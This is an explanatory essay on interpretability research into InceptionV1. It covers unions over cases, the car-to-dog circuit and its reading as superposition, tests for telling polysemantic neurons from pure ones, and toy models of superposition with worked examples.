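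Olah's team has published weights for four clear kinds of union: complex Gabor neurons, texture boundary detectors, line detectors that ignore hue, and dog heads. The black-and-white detector would be a fifth if one counts unions that inhibit. The team called only the Gabor and dog-head examples "unions over cases", but the other two fit the definition. The team also mentions at least three more possible unions in passing: the double curve detectors, some colour-contrast neurons in conv2d1 with greater invariance, and boundary detectors that ignore the direction of a colour change.

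These examples span early and middle layers, which is reasonable evidence that the motif is general within InceptionV1. However, one team selected all of them from one network, and the team did not report editing the weights that perform the union in any of them. Nobody has published a count of the neurons that use the motif, so its frequency is unknown.

### Finding families automatically

Finding these families by hand meant inspecting neurons one at a time. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated much of this work for mixed3b. A group crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. It reads the layer's activity for the original photograph and learns to predict the layer's activity for 32 versions of that photograph (16 rotations, each with and without a reflection).

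Each dictionary entry therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version. Rearranging the blocks has the same effect as rotating or reflecting the feature, so the similarity between features $i$ and $j$ can be defined as

$$S_{ij}=\max_g \cos\big(\mathbf f_i,\;g(\mathbf f_j)\big)$$

where $\mathbf f_i$ is the entry for feature $i$, and the cosine is 1 for two entries that point in the same direction. Two curve features in different orientations score highly because some rotation makes them match. When Gorton grouped features by this measure, the clusters largely matched the families that Olah's team had proposed. They were also easier to separate than the clusters from an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

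Comparing the blocks within one entry shows the symmetry of a single feature. The blocks for a curve feature match again only after a full turn, while those for a line feature match after 180 degrees. A line looks the same after a half-turn, so this match doesn't make the line feature a union. A better candidate would be a feature whose blocks match even though the transformation visibly changes the image, for example by moving the fine texture to the other side of a boundary. Someone would then have to trace the weights to see whether separate cases feed the feature, which Gorton did not do. Applying the method to layers 4a to 4c, using only the original and mirrored photographs, could show whether they contain circuits similar to the dog-head circuit.

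Some evidence also suggests that these families are more than a convenient way to sort neurons. Olah and colleagues trained a network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, as they made no effort to tune it, but it still learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors.

A theoretical result also supports this. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) proves that if a network is equivariant from input to output, and its function determines its weights in a suitable sense, then some choice of weights computes the same function with every layer equivariant as well. Equivariance includes the case where the transformation leaves the output unchanged, as in a classifier that gives a photograph and its mirror image the same scores. Such a classifier must discard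 the difference between left and right at some layer, and a union is one way to do that. InceptionV1 is only roughly symmetric, so the theorem makes mirrored families less surprising but doesn't predict where the network will join them.

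## What did the car circuit show, and why was it called superposition?

A union over cases joins things that belong together, such as the two profiles of a dog. The third circuit that Olah and colleagues describe is much harder to understand, because a signal for cars goes into neurons for dogs.

### From wheels and windows to dogs

The circuit centres on neuron 4c:447, which detects cars. In the diagram by Olah and colleagues, it takes input from three neurons in the previous layer, 4b:237, 4b:491 and 4b:373. The weights favour car windows in the upper part of the neuron's receptive field and wheels in the lower part.

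In the next layer, 4d, the team found that the car signal spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. This was surprising because 4d could have contained a more refined car detector, just as the curve detectors in 3b refine earlier curve detectors. The diagram links to three of the dog neurons, 4d:417, 4d:277 and 4d:241. Olah and colleagues give no numerical weights for these connections and don't report how strongly the three neurons respond to photographs of cars, so a car might excite them half as much as a dog does, or a tenth as much.

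Layer 4d stacks the outputs of its four branches in order, so the neuron numbering puts 4d:241 and 4d:277 in the 3x3 branch and 4d:417 in the 5x5 branch. The car signal therefore passes through a bottleneck of 144 neurons to reach the first two and a bottleneck of only 32 to reach the third. If any neuron in the 5x5 branch uses the car signal, that signal has to share those 32 neurons with everything else the branch needs, and some of it could leak into neurons that have no use for it. The weights in the diagram are multiplied through the bottleneck and ignore its ReLU.

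### The argument that the mixing was deliberate

Olah and colleagues used the circuit to explain where polysemantic neurons come from, including 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and car fronts. The network already had a pure car neuron, 4c:447, and then mixed its output with other features. This counted against the possibility that neurons responding to both cars and dogs were hard to avoid because the network couldn't easily detect the two separately. The team concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate".

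The network could easily have kept the car signal separate. A neuron in the 1x1 branch of 4d with a weight of 1 from 4c:447, zero weights from everything else and zero bias would copy the car detector exactly. The detector's output comes from a ReLU, so it is never negative, and a second ReLU would leave it unchanged. But the copy would use one of the layer's 528 neurons. The team proposed that superposition lets the network use fewer neurons and conserve them for more important tasks.

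Sharing neurons is only useful if later layers can still tell the features apart. Olah and colleagues argued that a later layer can accurately retrieve the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't occur together. Because a convolutional network repeats its calculation at every position, "together" means in the same part of the photograph. Retrieving the dog feature would therefore be a problem if the dog were leaning out of a car window, but might not be if it were at the other end of the street.

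A footnote completes the argument with geometry. The activity of $n$ neurons is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and each feature has a direction in that space. At most $n$ directions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

A small example shows how a ReLU layer can fit so many directions even though its activity is never negative. Suppose 470 neurons are arranged in ten columns of 47, with the columns numbered 0 to 9 and the neurons in each column numbered 0 to 46. Each pair of whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 46 defines a feature, which activates one neuron in each column $x$, the one whose number is the remainder of $ax+b$ after division by 47. Two different features share at most one neuron, for much the same reason that two different straight lines cross at most once. If each feature gives its ten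 neurons an activity of $1/\sqrt{10}$, the cosine between any two different features is at most 0.1, which is close to the 0 of a right angle. This gives $47^2=2{,}209$ features in 470 neurons. Adding a term in $x^2$ raises the number to $47^3=103{,}823$, but two features can then share two neurons and have a cosine of 0.2.

Even if there is room for the directions, a later layer may not be able to read them. In the smaller scheme, each present feature can add 0.1 to the reading for another feature, so ten of them could make an absent feature look present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this error interference in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They argue that it does little harm when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because they seldom interfere and a nonlinearity such as a ReLU can filter out small errors.

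### Four dog neurons and a car

Suppose a layer has four neurons and each detects one dog feature (the numbers are again illustrative). Dog feature 1 produces the activity $(1,0,0,0)$, dog feature 2 produces $(0,1,0,0)$, and so on. A car has no neuron of its own and produces $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$, so the layer represents five features with four neurons. When several features are present, their contributions add up, as overlapping waves do in physics, where this is also called superposition.

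Let $a_1$ to $a_4$ be the activity of the four neurons. A later layer could recover the car and the first dog feature with

$$\text{car}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5\,(a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4)-0.5\big),\qquad \text{dog}_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(a_1-\frac{a_2+a_3+a_4}{3}\Big)$$

| What is present | Activity of the four neurons | Car readout | Readout of dog feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
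| Dog feature 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Dog features 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Car and dog feature 1 | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| All four dog features at half strength | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

Both readouts work when only a car or only one dog feature is present. The car brings the sum to 2, half of which is 1, and subtracting the threshold leaves 0.5. The dog feature brings the sum to 1, half of which equals the threshold, so the car readout stays at zero. Elhage and colleagues later found that negative biases in their trained models also discard small amounts of interference. The dog readout instead subtracts the mean of the other three neurons from the first, which removes the car completely because a car raises all four neurons equally.

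The dog readout even survives a car and a dog in the same place. It still gives 1, while the car readout doubles.

Two dog features together are a bigger problem, because they produce a false car reading of 0.5, the same as for a real car. Other weights would not fix this. With weights $w_1$ to $w_4$, a car contributes $(w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4)/2$ to the readout, and dog features $i$ and $j$ together contribute $w_i+w_j$. The average of $w_i+w_j$ over the six possible pairs equals the car's contribution, so at least one pair must excite the readout at least as much as a car does. A readout with an extra layer could separate a car from two full-strength dog features, since only the car activates all four neurons. But four dog features at half strength produce exactly the same activity as a car, so no later calculation can tell them apart.

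In real photographs, dog features usually appear together. A single head has a snout, eyes and fur, and several dog neurons may respond to it at the same position. Recovering the car signal therefore requires more than cars and dogs not occurring together. The dog features that share the signal would also have to rarely appear together, or the signal would have to spread over many more neurons.

How many more depends on how much error the readout can tolerate. If a car activates $k$ dog neurons equally, with $1/\sqrt{k}$ each, and the readout uses the same numbers as weights, then a car contributes 1 and each full-strength dog feature contributes $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 100 neurons, ten dog features together contribute as much as a car. With the three neurons in the diagram, one dog feature contributes 0.58, which puts the car and dog features at an angle of about 55 degrees. That is far from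 a right angle, so the geometric argument works only if the car signal reaches far more neurons than the diagram shows. Olah and colleagues write only that it spreads over "a number of" them.

### What the team saw and what they inferred

Cammarata and Olah found the car circuit in 2019. They observed weights leading from a neuron they had named for cars to neurons they had named for dogs. The rest of the account is inference, starting with the claim that the network doesn't create another pure car detector in the next layer, 4d. Confirming this would require checking all 528 neurons in that layer, and Olah and colleagues don't report doing so.

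The interpretation of this circuit depends heavily on whether 4d really lacks a pure car detector. InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a module, and its final layer has to distinguish sports cars from minivans, so information about cars must pass through 4d. If 4d has no pure car neuron, later layers have to recover that information from mixed neurons or from neurons for parts such as wheels. If it does have one, the connections to the dog neurons could be a side branch that later layers don't need.

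The diagram also stops at 4d, one layer before any readout could happen. If the readout worked as in the four-neuron example, a car neuron in 4e would have similar positive weights from all the dog neurons that receive the car signal, together with a negative bias. A dog neuron in 4e would have a positive weight from one of them and negative weights from the others. Olah and colleagues showed neither pattern. Cammarata recalls that they thought of the dog neurons as a "high-dimensional hiding place" from which later neurons would read the car back out, but he now says that nothing reads that combination.

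We can learn even less about purpose from the weights. A network has no intentions, so "deliberate" can only mean that gradient descent mixed the features because doing so reduced the error. The pure neuron in 4c shows that the network could separate cars from dogs, but the mixing in 4d might still have happened because nothing prevented it. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, a stray weight from a car detector to a dog neuron adds little error, so training would do little to remove it. This would be true whether the mixing was deliberate or accidental, so how rarely cars and dogs appear together can't help us decide between the two.

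A spread like this also doesn't prove that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose the fourth neuron in the example has no dog feature and responds only to cars. The layer now has four features in four neurons, and $2a_4$ recovers the car exactly, while $a_1-a_4$, $a_2-a_4$ and $a_3-a_4$ recover the three dog features. Three of the neurons are still polysemantic, but the features don't interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues note more generally that every neuron can take part in representing every input without any superposition. Establishing superposition in this sense would require counting the features in 4d as well as finding polysemantic neurons.

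The same group, which included Olah, wrote in 2022 that they knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition of features in a neural network. By that standard, the car circuit only suggested superposition. The 2020 essay had listed superposition among the patterns that the team kept seeing in InceptionV1 and other models, but Cammarata remembers the car circuit as the only case he ever saw.

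### Twenty-five connections in one weight

The explanation mattered to the team because polysemantic neurons threatened their whole method, with 25 possible connections between two neurons of five meanings each.

In a smaller example, a weight of 0.6 connects a neuron for cars and dogs to a neuron for trucks and cats. Cars could help to detect trucks, since both have wheels, and dogs could help to detect cats, since both have fur. The links from cars to cats and from dogs to trucks make no sense. But all four connections share the same weight, so training can't strengthen one without strengthening the others. We can't tell from the weight alone which connections reduced the error during training and which are side effects. The problem also grows with depth. If every neuron on a four-layer path, the length of the dog-head circuit, had five meanings, there would be $5^4=625$ possible combinations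 of meanings.

Looking at several weights together can help, but it can also mislead. In the four-neuron example, the readout for dog feature 1 has a weight of 1 from the first neuron and $-1/3$ from each of the others. The negative weights cancel the response to cars, but someone who knew these only as dog neurons would probably conclude that the dog features compete, as the left-facing and right-facing heads do. The car readout would look even stranger, because its only inputs are four dog neurons, all with positive weights.

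To read such weights correctly, one has to calculate the connection from a feature's direction instead of from a neuron, by multiplying each weight by the activity that the feature produces in that neuron and adding up the results. For the dog readout, the car's total is $0.5-3\times\frac{1}{3}\times 0.5=0$, so cars have no net connection to it, even though the weights appear to show competition. The calculation is simple once the directions are known, but they have to be found first.

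Olah and colleagues hoped to get around this by "unfolding" a network, or rewriting it so that pure features replace the polysemantic neurons. The alternative was to train networks that don't develop such neurons. They noted that researchers studying disentangled representations were working on essentially the same problem, although mostly with already known features in generative models.

This reading of the car circuit made unfolding look more feasible. If the network had never separated cars from dogs, there might be no pure features to recover, but the network has a car neuron and then mixes it into the next layer, which suggests that the mixture is made of pure features. Unfolding would turn the example's four neurons into five, one for the car and one for each dog feature. The car readout would then have a weight of 1 from the car neuron and 0.5 from each dog neuron, and the researcher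 would still have to decide whether those 0.5s are part of what the network computes or just interference.

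## How can a union be told apart from an unrelated mixture?

A neuron that responds to both left-facing and right-facing dog heads can compute the same function as one that responds to both cats and cars. That function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-b)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the outputs of two earlier detectors and the threshold $b$ is low enough for either to activate the neuron. Olah and colleagues call the neuron a union over cases when the detectors respond to two views of a dog's head, and polysemantic when they respond to a cat's face and the front of a car.

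Their glossary contrasts polysemantic neurons with "real" (their quotation marks) multifaceted ones, such as the dog-head detector, but doesn't explain how to tell which kind a given neuron is.

A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts may also be detecting a single feature, such as a shape they share. It would then be a pure neuron, and "cats and cars" would be an incomplete list of examples of that feature. Cammarata now takes this view of 4e:55, the best-known polysemantic neuron. So we need to find out whether such a neuron has several cases and, if it does, whether they belong together.

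### One property or several cases?

Nguyen and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their clustering method to hidden-layer neurons, using the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated each neuron most. One neuron's synthetic image looked like a scuba diver merged with a turtle. The 15 photographs that activated it most included both, along with whales and sharks, so "something underwater" seemed a better name. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clustering had failed to separate several cases or the neuron represented something more abstract. Two other methods, which trace a response back to the parts of the photograph that caused it, didn't settle the question.

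One difficulty with clustering is that someone has to choose the number of clusters. Nguyen and colleagues set the number by hand and called finding the true number an open question. Automatic clustering still needs a threshold. For one neuron in *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (2023), any threshold between about 16 and 28 gives two clusters, but 15 gives three. A pure neuron can also produce several clusters. If a neuron detects V shapes, the photographs of flames and fox faces that activate it will fall into different clusters because they differ in almost every other way.

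Cutting connections is more informative. If cats and cars reach a neuron through separate detectors, cutting the connection from the cat detector should remove the response to cats but not the response to cars. If the neuron detects a shape that cats and cars share, cutting the inputs that carry the shape should weaken both responses. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) similarly find the circuit behind each of a neuron's features and split the neuron into several "virtual" neurons, each with one feature.

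But a union would pass this test as easily as an unrelated mixture, because signals for left-facing and right-facing heads also reach the neuron through separate pathways. The test can also make a pure neuron look multifaceted. A V detector might respond to furry Vs through some earlier neurons and metallic Vs through others, and cutting the connections from the first group would then remove only its response to animals.

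### Do the cases belong together?

The dog-head circuit lines up the snouts of both kinds of head, which is good evidence for a union. There is no obvious reason why training would line up a cat's face with a car's front, since they have no part in common to align. A lack of alignment is much weaker evidence against a union. Complex Gabor neurons, for example, form a union using a single weight from each input, so those weights can't have a spatial layout.

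Mutual inhibition is weaker evidence of a union. The left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other, but a classifier could also benefit from inhibition between cats and cars, because a patch that shows a cat's face is unlikely to show a car's front. Negative weights may reflect only that two cases rarely occur in the same place. They can also cancel interference, as in the four-neuron example of a car hidden among dog features.

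How later neurons use the result is more relevant. After a union, they shouldn't need to know which case occurred. A neuron for huskies can use a dog-head signal without a second input for the direction of the head. After an unrelated mixture, later neurons have to separate the cases again. Suppose $N$ is 1 for a cat's face or a car's front, $F$ is 1 for fur, and a later cat neuron computes

$$\text{cat}=\mathrm{ReLU}(N+F-1)$$

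A cat's face gives 1, while a car's front gives 0 because it has no fur. A fur rug also gives 0 because it doesn't activate $N$. The cat neuron depends on $F$ to distinguish $N$'s two cases.

But the same weights make equally good sense if $N$ detects a V shape. The cat neuron then responds to furry Vs, much as a bicycle neuron might combine wheels with handlebars. How later neurons use $N$ can therefore help distinguish a union from an unrelated mixture, but it can't distinguish the mixture from a pure detector for a part that cats and cars share.

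One could test how later layers use a neuron by switching it off and recording which of the 1,000 category scores change. For a dog-head union, the changes should be similar for a photograph and its mirror image. If switching off $N$ lowers cat scores on photographs of cats and car scores on photographs of cars, later layers are separating the cases. Similar changes wouldn't prove a union, because the neuron might raise both cat and car scores every time it fires, while other neurons cancel the wrong ones. One would also have to check that the categories it supports are related.

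Looking at a neuron's output can change whether it seems to be a union or an unrelated mixture. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes to two very different facts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output, so it works like a union even though its inputs seem unrelated. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

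Cammarata describes a similar mistake with a neuron for the Titanic. The neuron appeared to have several unrelated functions, but on inspection it was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Two cases don't have to look alike to belong together. Neuroscientists found a neuron in the human brain that responds both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry in costume and to her printed name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports neurons of this type in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and calls them extreme examples of multifaceted neurons. Someone who looked only for a common shape would wrongly classify the Halle Berry neuron as an unrelated mixture.

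### The two readings of 4e:55

The 2020 reading of 4e:55 as an unrelated mixture of cat faces, car fronts and cat legs was based on synthetic images that showed the three cases separately. Olah and colleagues argued that such images show what causes the neuron to respond, because the optimisation adds everything in them to increase that response. The example became standard teaching material, and AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* uses it to introduce the idea, saying that there is no shared feature "as far as anyone can tell".

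Cammarata now interprets the neuron as a V-shape detector. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an October 2026 article on a Chinese technology site, lists pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray from fireboats as examples. It also describes two changes in method. Cammarata's team constrained the optimisation to follow the path of activations that real photographs produce, and looked for images that suppress the neuron as well as images that excite it. Round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

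On this account, the older images misled people because the optimisation took shortcuts. ImageNet has many photographs of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in images that were supposed to show only what the neuron detects. This is plausible, but it doesn't entirely discount the earlier evidence. If adding whiskers raises the response, the neuron is at least slightly sensitive to them, and we need to know how much they matter compared with the outline.

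The flames and fireboats are the best evidence for the new reading, because a neuron that detects only cats and cars wouldn't be expected to respond to either. If they excite 4e:55 about as strongly as cat faces do, the list from 2020 was at least incomplete. But they don't show that a V shape is sufficient or necessary to activate the neuron.

The negative end is harder to interpret. Because of the ReLU, later layers receive the same value, zero, for a ball as for a blank wall. Every weighted sum also has some input that suppresses it most. A cat-and-car neuron might have negative weights from round dog faces simply because they are easy to confuse with cats. But the suppressing images also seem to share one shape, roughly the opposite of a V, which helps Cammarata's case.

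The description "V shape" needs an orientation, because it covers a large share of photographs if upright Vs, inverted Vs and the spaces between legs all count. A fox's face narrows toward the bottom and an ordinary flame toward the top, though a jet of flame can fan out in either direction. 雷峰网's list of examples omits the cat legs. Two legs planted apart form an upside-down V, the gap between crossed legs can form an upright one, and legs standing side by side are nearly parallel.

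Images in which the shape and the object come apart would test the two readings directly:

| Image | Prediction for a V detector | Prediction for a cat-and-car mixture |
|---|---|---|
| V drawn in plain lines | Strong | Weak |
| V-shaped spray from a fireboat | Strong | Weak |
| Cat's face with whiskers and a round outline | Weak | Strong |
| Car with a flat, boxy front | Weak | Strong |
| Cat's legs, parallel | Weak | Strong |

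The results could fall in between. A neuron might respond moderately to any V but strongly only to a furry or shiny one. Neither description would then be adequate.

Researchers have run stricter tests of this sort on the curve detectors. *Curve Detectors* looks at photographs across the whole range of activation strengths. A second case that excites the neuron only moderately may be missing from the photographs that activate it most. As in the rotation test used on the curve detectors, rotating a fireboat's spray in steps would show which orientations 4e:55 responds to.

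The weights should also be easier to read here than in the car circuit. The first 256 neurons of layer 4e form its 1x1 branch, so 4e:55 has one weight from each of the 528 neurons in 4d, with no bottleneck in between. If the V reading is right, the largest positive weights should come from neurons for many kinds of pointed shapes. A mixture should instead have large positive weights from both cat neurons and car neurons, and removing the cat neurons should leave the response to cars mostly intact.

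A 1x1 neuron takes input from a single position, so there is no spatial layout to examine. It can't arrange slanted edges into a V, so neurons in 4d must already combine them. The result will also depend on how those neurons are labeled. Cammarata has renamed some of the supposed dog neurons in 4d as well, so a large weight from one of them may not be a link to dogs.

### Could a V fit any mixture?

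People are good at finding something in common between unrelated objects. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* shows a neuron that responds to toilet paper rolls and to the faces of one breed of dog. "A rounded thing with a dark spot in the middle" would cover both, since a roll has a hole and a dog has a nose. That description might be right, but we can't tell from how easy it was to think of.

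A description that fits several strong examples may fit them by chance. Suppose an observer can draw on 1,000 descriptions of shape, colour, texture and setting, and each fits one object in ten, independently of the others. Two objects chosen at random will share about ten descriptions, since $1{,}000\times 0.1^2=10$. Four objects will share only 0.1 on average, so a description that fits four strong examples is real evidence if nobody selected the examples to match it. But if the observer can pick from twenty strong photographs, about 133 of the 1,000 descriptions will fit at least four of the twenty by chance.

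Broad descriptions make this worse. If "V shape" and the other descriptions each fit three objects in ten, four random objects will share about eight of them. Consistently round shapes at the negative end would strengthen the case, because the same idea would have to explain both ends. This again depends on how the examples were selected.

A more reliable approach is to fix the description first and then use it to predict responses to new images. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. Its tests include simulating a neuron's activations from its description and writing new inputs to match the description. It also uses random directions, meaning arbitrary combinations of neurons, as a baseline. If observers can describe random combinations of neurons in 4e as accurately as they can describe 4e:55, the V reflects their ingenuity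 more than it reflects the neuron's behavior.

No critic seems to have published a test of the V reading. The replies reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) concern Cammarata's broader argument. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. Potts's objection would carry less weight for 4e:55 if the V description correctly predicted how the neuron responds to images such as a boxy car.

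### What the word "unrelated" describes

Whether things seem unrelated depends partly on the concepts a person has. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a neuron that detects entropy, a measure of disorder or uncertainty, which would look polysemantic to someone without that concept. Tigges and colleagues describe a language-model neuron for "Colorado" with a rare second mode for "Tornado". The two words have similar endings but little connection in meaning, so whether they are related depends on whether spelling counts.

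Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as "one thing", but argues that the reason the cases share a neuron matters more. Cammarata proposes that the neuron usually grew from one case into adjacent ones during training, a process called recursive generalization. Researchers can check this by saving copies of the network during training. However, "adjacent" needs to be defined as carefully as "unrelated", because a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things.

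Other parts of the question don't depend on vocabulary, such as whether a flame activates 4e:55 and whether later neurons need information about which case occurred. The dog heads share both a name and a use, since a husky is a husky whichever way it faces. The cases that activate 4e:55 may share a description without sharing a use. Even if every image that activates it contains a V, the final layer still has to label a cat and a sports car differently, so later neurons must get the difference from somewhere else. A successful V description would make 4e:55 a pure neuron, but it wouldn't make cats and cars a union in the sense that left-facing and right-facing dogs are.

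## Which parts of the 2020 account did later theory confirm or change?

The idea behind superposition is older than the car circuit. Elhage and colleagues trace it to work by Sanjeev Arora and others on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Arora's group suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings is a weighted sum of embeddings for the separate meanings. The embedding of "bank", for instance, would combine one for a riverbank and one for a place that lends money. Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other kinds of embedding. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing already knew that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of weighted sums if most of the numbers are zero.

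Nobody has a complete list of the features in an InceptionV1 layer, so nobody can compare the number of features with the number of neurons. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial features they had chosen.

### A network with known features

Each input to these toy models is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

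$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden layer $h$, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

A feature's importance represents how much it would matter to a real task. In an ImageNet classifier, a detector for floppy ears might matter a lot because it helps distinguish dog breeds.

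One can now test for superposition by counting the features that a layer represents. A feature's column has a length close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if the network ignores it. If more than $m$ columns have a length close to 1, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues first used a small network with 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden dimensions. A version without the ReLU always kept only the five most important features. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was present in every input. As the features became sparser, it started to represent more than five, and the less important ones were the first to share dimensions. A larger network, with 80 features and 20 dimensions, behaved the same way.

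The ReLU makes this possible by removing some of the interference. Suppose only one feature is present, with value 1. Adding up the loss over all the choices of that feature gives

$$L_1=\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the interference. Without the ReLU, any overlap between two directions would add to the loss. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is present, and a negative bias can also remove the effect of small positive overlaps.

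### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through this case for binary features, each present independently with probability $p$. The weights are 1 and $-1$, so the hidden number is $h=x_1-x_2$. The network reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

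| Features present | $h$ | Reconstruction | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | $(1-p)^2$ |
| First only | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| Second only | $-1$ | (0, 1) | 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | $p^2$ |

Reconstruction fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. The expected error is therefore $2p^2$. The alternative is to use the hidden number for the first feature alone and always output zero for the second. The error is then 1 whenever the second feature is present, or $p$ on average. Sharing is better when $2p^2<p$, which means $p$ is below 0.5. At $p=0.05$, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

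Shi and colleagues add that a network that drops the second feature could reduce its error to $p(1-p)$ by using a bias to always predict that feature's average, $p$. The sharing scheme in the table beats this only when $p$ is below one third. But biases can also improve sharing. If both weights shrink to $\pm\sqrt{1-c}$ and both biases are set to $c$, where $c=p^2/(p^2+(1-p)^2)$, the network still reconstructs a single feature exactly, and when $h$ is zero it outputs $c$, the best available guess, instead of zero. Sharing then has the lower error for every $p$ below 0.5 again.

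A linear readout can't do this. According to Shi and colleagues, the best linear estimate of either feature from $h$ leaves half of that feature's variance unexplained, no matter how rare the features are.

### Saving neurons as a trade-off

The toy models support the 2020 proposal that superposition saves neurons for more important tasks, and show when this benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

Suppose the first feature in the two-feature case has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$. The loss is $Ip$ if the network drops the second feature, $p$ if it drops the first, and $(1+I)p^2$ if the two share the dimension. When $I$ is less than 1, sharing gives the lowest loss if $p<I/(1+I)$, and otherwise dropping the second feature does. When $I$ is greater than 1, sharing gives the lowest loss if $p<1/(1+I)$, and otherwise dropping the first feature does. A feature with a tenth of the other's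 importance is therefore worth storing only if each is present in fewer than about 9% of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a grid of sparsities and importances. They found the same three outcomes: the second feature was absent, shared the dimension, or had it to itself. Because the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, they called the change from one to another a phase change, by analogy with ice melting.

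Others who repeated the experiment found complications. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the loss exactly for a version without biases and found that some transitions are gradual. There is also a fourth outcome when both features are important and often present: they get nearly the same weight, so the network can't distinguish them. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, reported that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. The exact boundaries therefore don't apply to InceptionV1.

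The calculation also suggests which features should share a dimension. Sharing between two features with importances $I_i$ and $I_j$ adds $(I_i+I_j)p^2$ to the loss, so pairing the two least important features gives the smallest increase. With three features of importance 1, 0.5 and 0.2, two dimensions, and $p=0.05$, dropping the third feature adds 0.01 to the loss. Pairing it with the first adds 0.003, and with the second 0.00175.

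This fits slightly awkwardly with the 2020 reading of the car circuit. If the dog neurons in layer 4d are among the most important in a classifier that has so many breeds to separate, the car feature should share neurons with something less important. But each dog neuron might matter little if many others do similar work, and no one has measured the importance of either the dog or the car features.

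### Are the directions almost orthogonal?

The geometric argument in 2020 was that a layer has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues could measure the directions that training actually produced. They used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

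Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. A feature that overlaps with no other has $D_i=1$. Two features in opposite directions have $D_i=1/(1+1)=\tfrac12$. Three features at 120 degrees to each other overlap by $-\tfrac12$, so each has $D_i=1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=\tfrac23$.

The measured values clustered at such fractions. Besides opposite pairs and triangles, the shapes included tetrahedra ($\tfrac34$), pentagons ($\tfrac25$) and square antiprisms ($\tfrac38$). Many of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of their model, and Shi and colleagues report that a similar model with a different loss produced one large block of overlapping features instead.

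These arrangements differ from the 2020 account. Features in the same opposite pair or triangle are far from orthogonal and interfere strongly, while features in different groups are exactly orthogonal and don't interfere at all. Opposite directions work well because the ReLU already removes negative interference.

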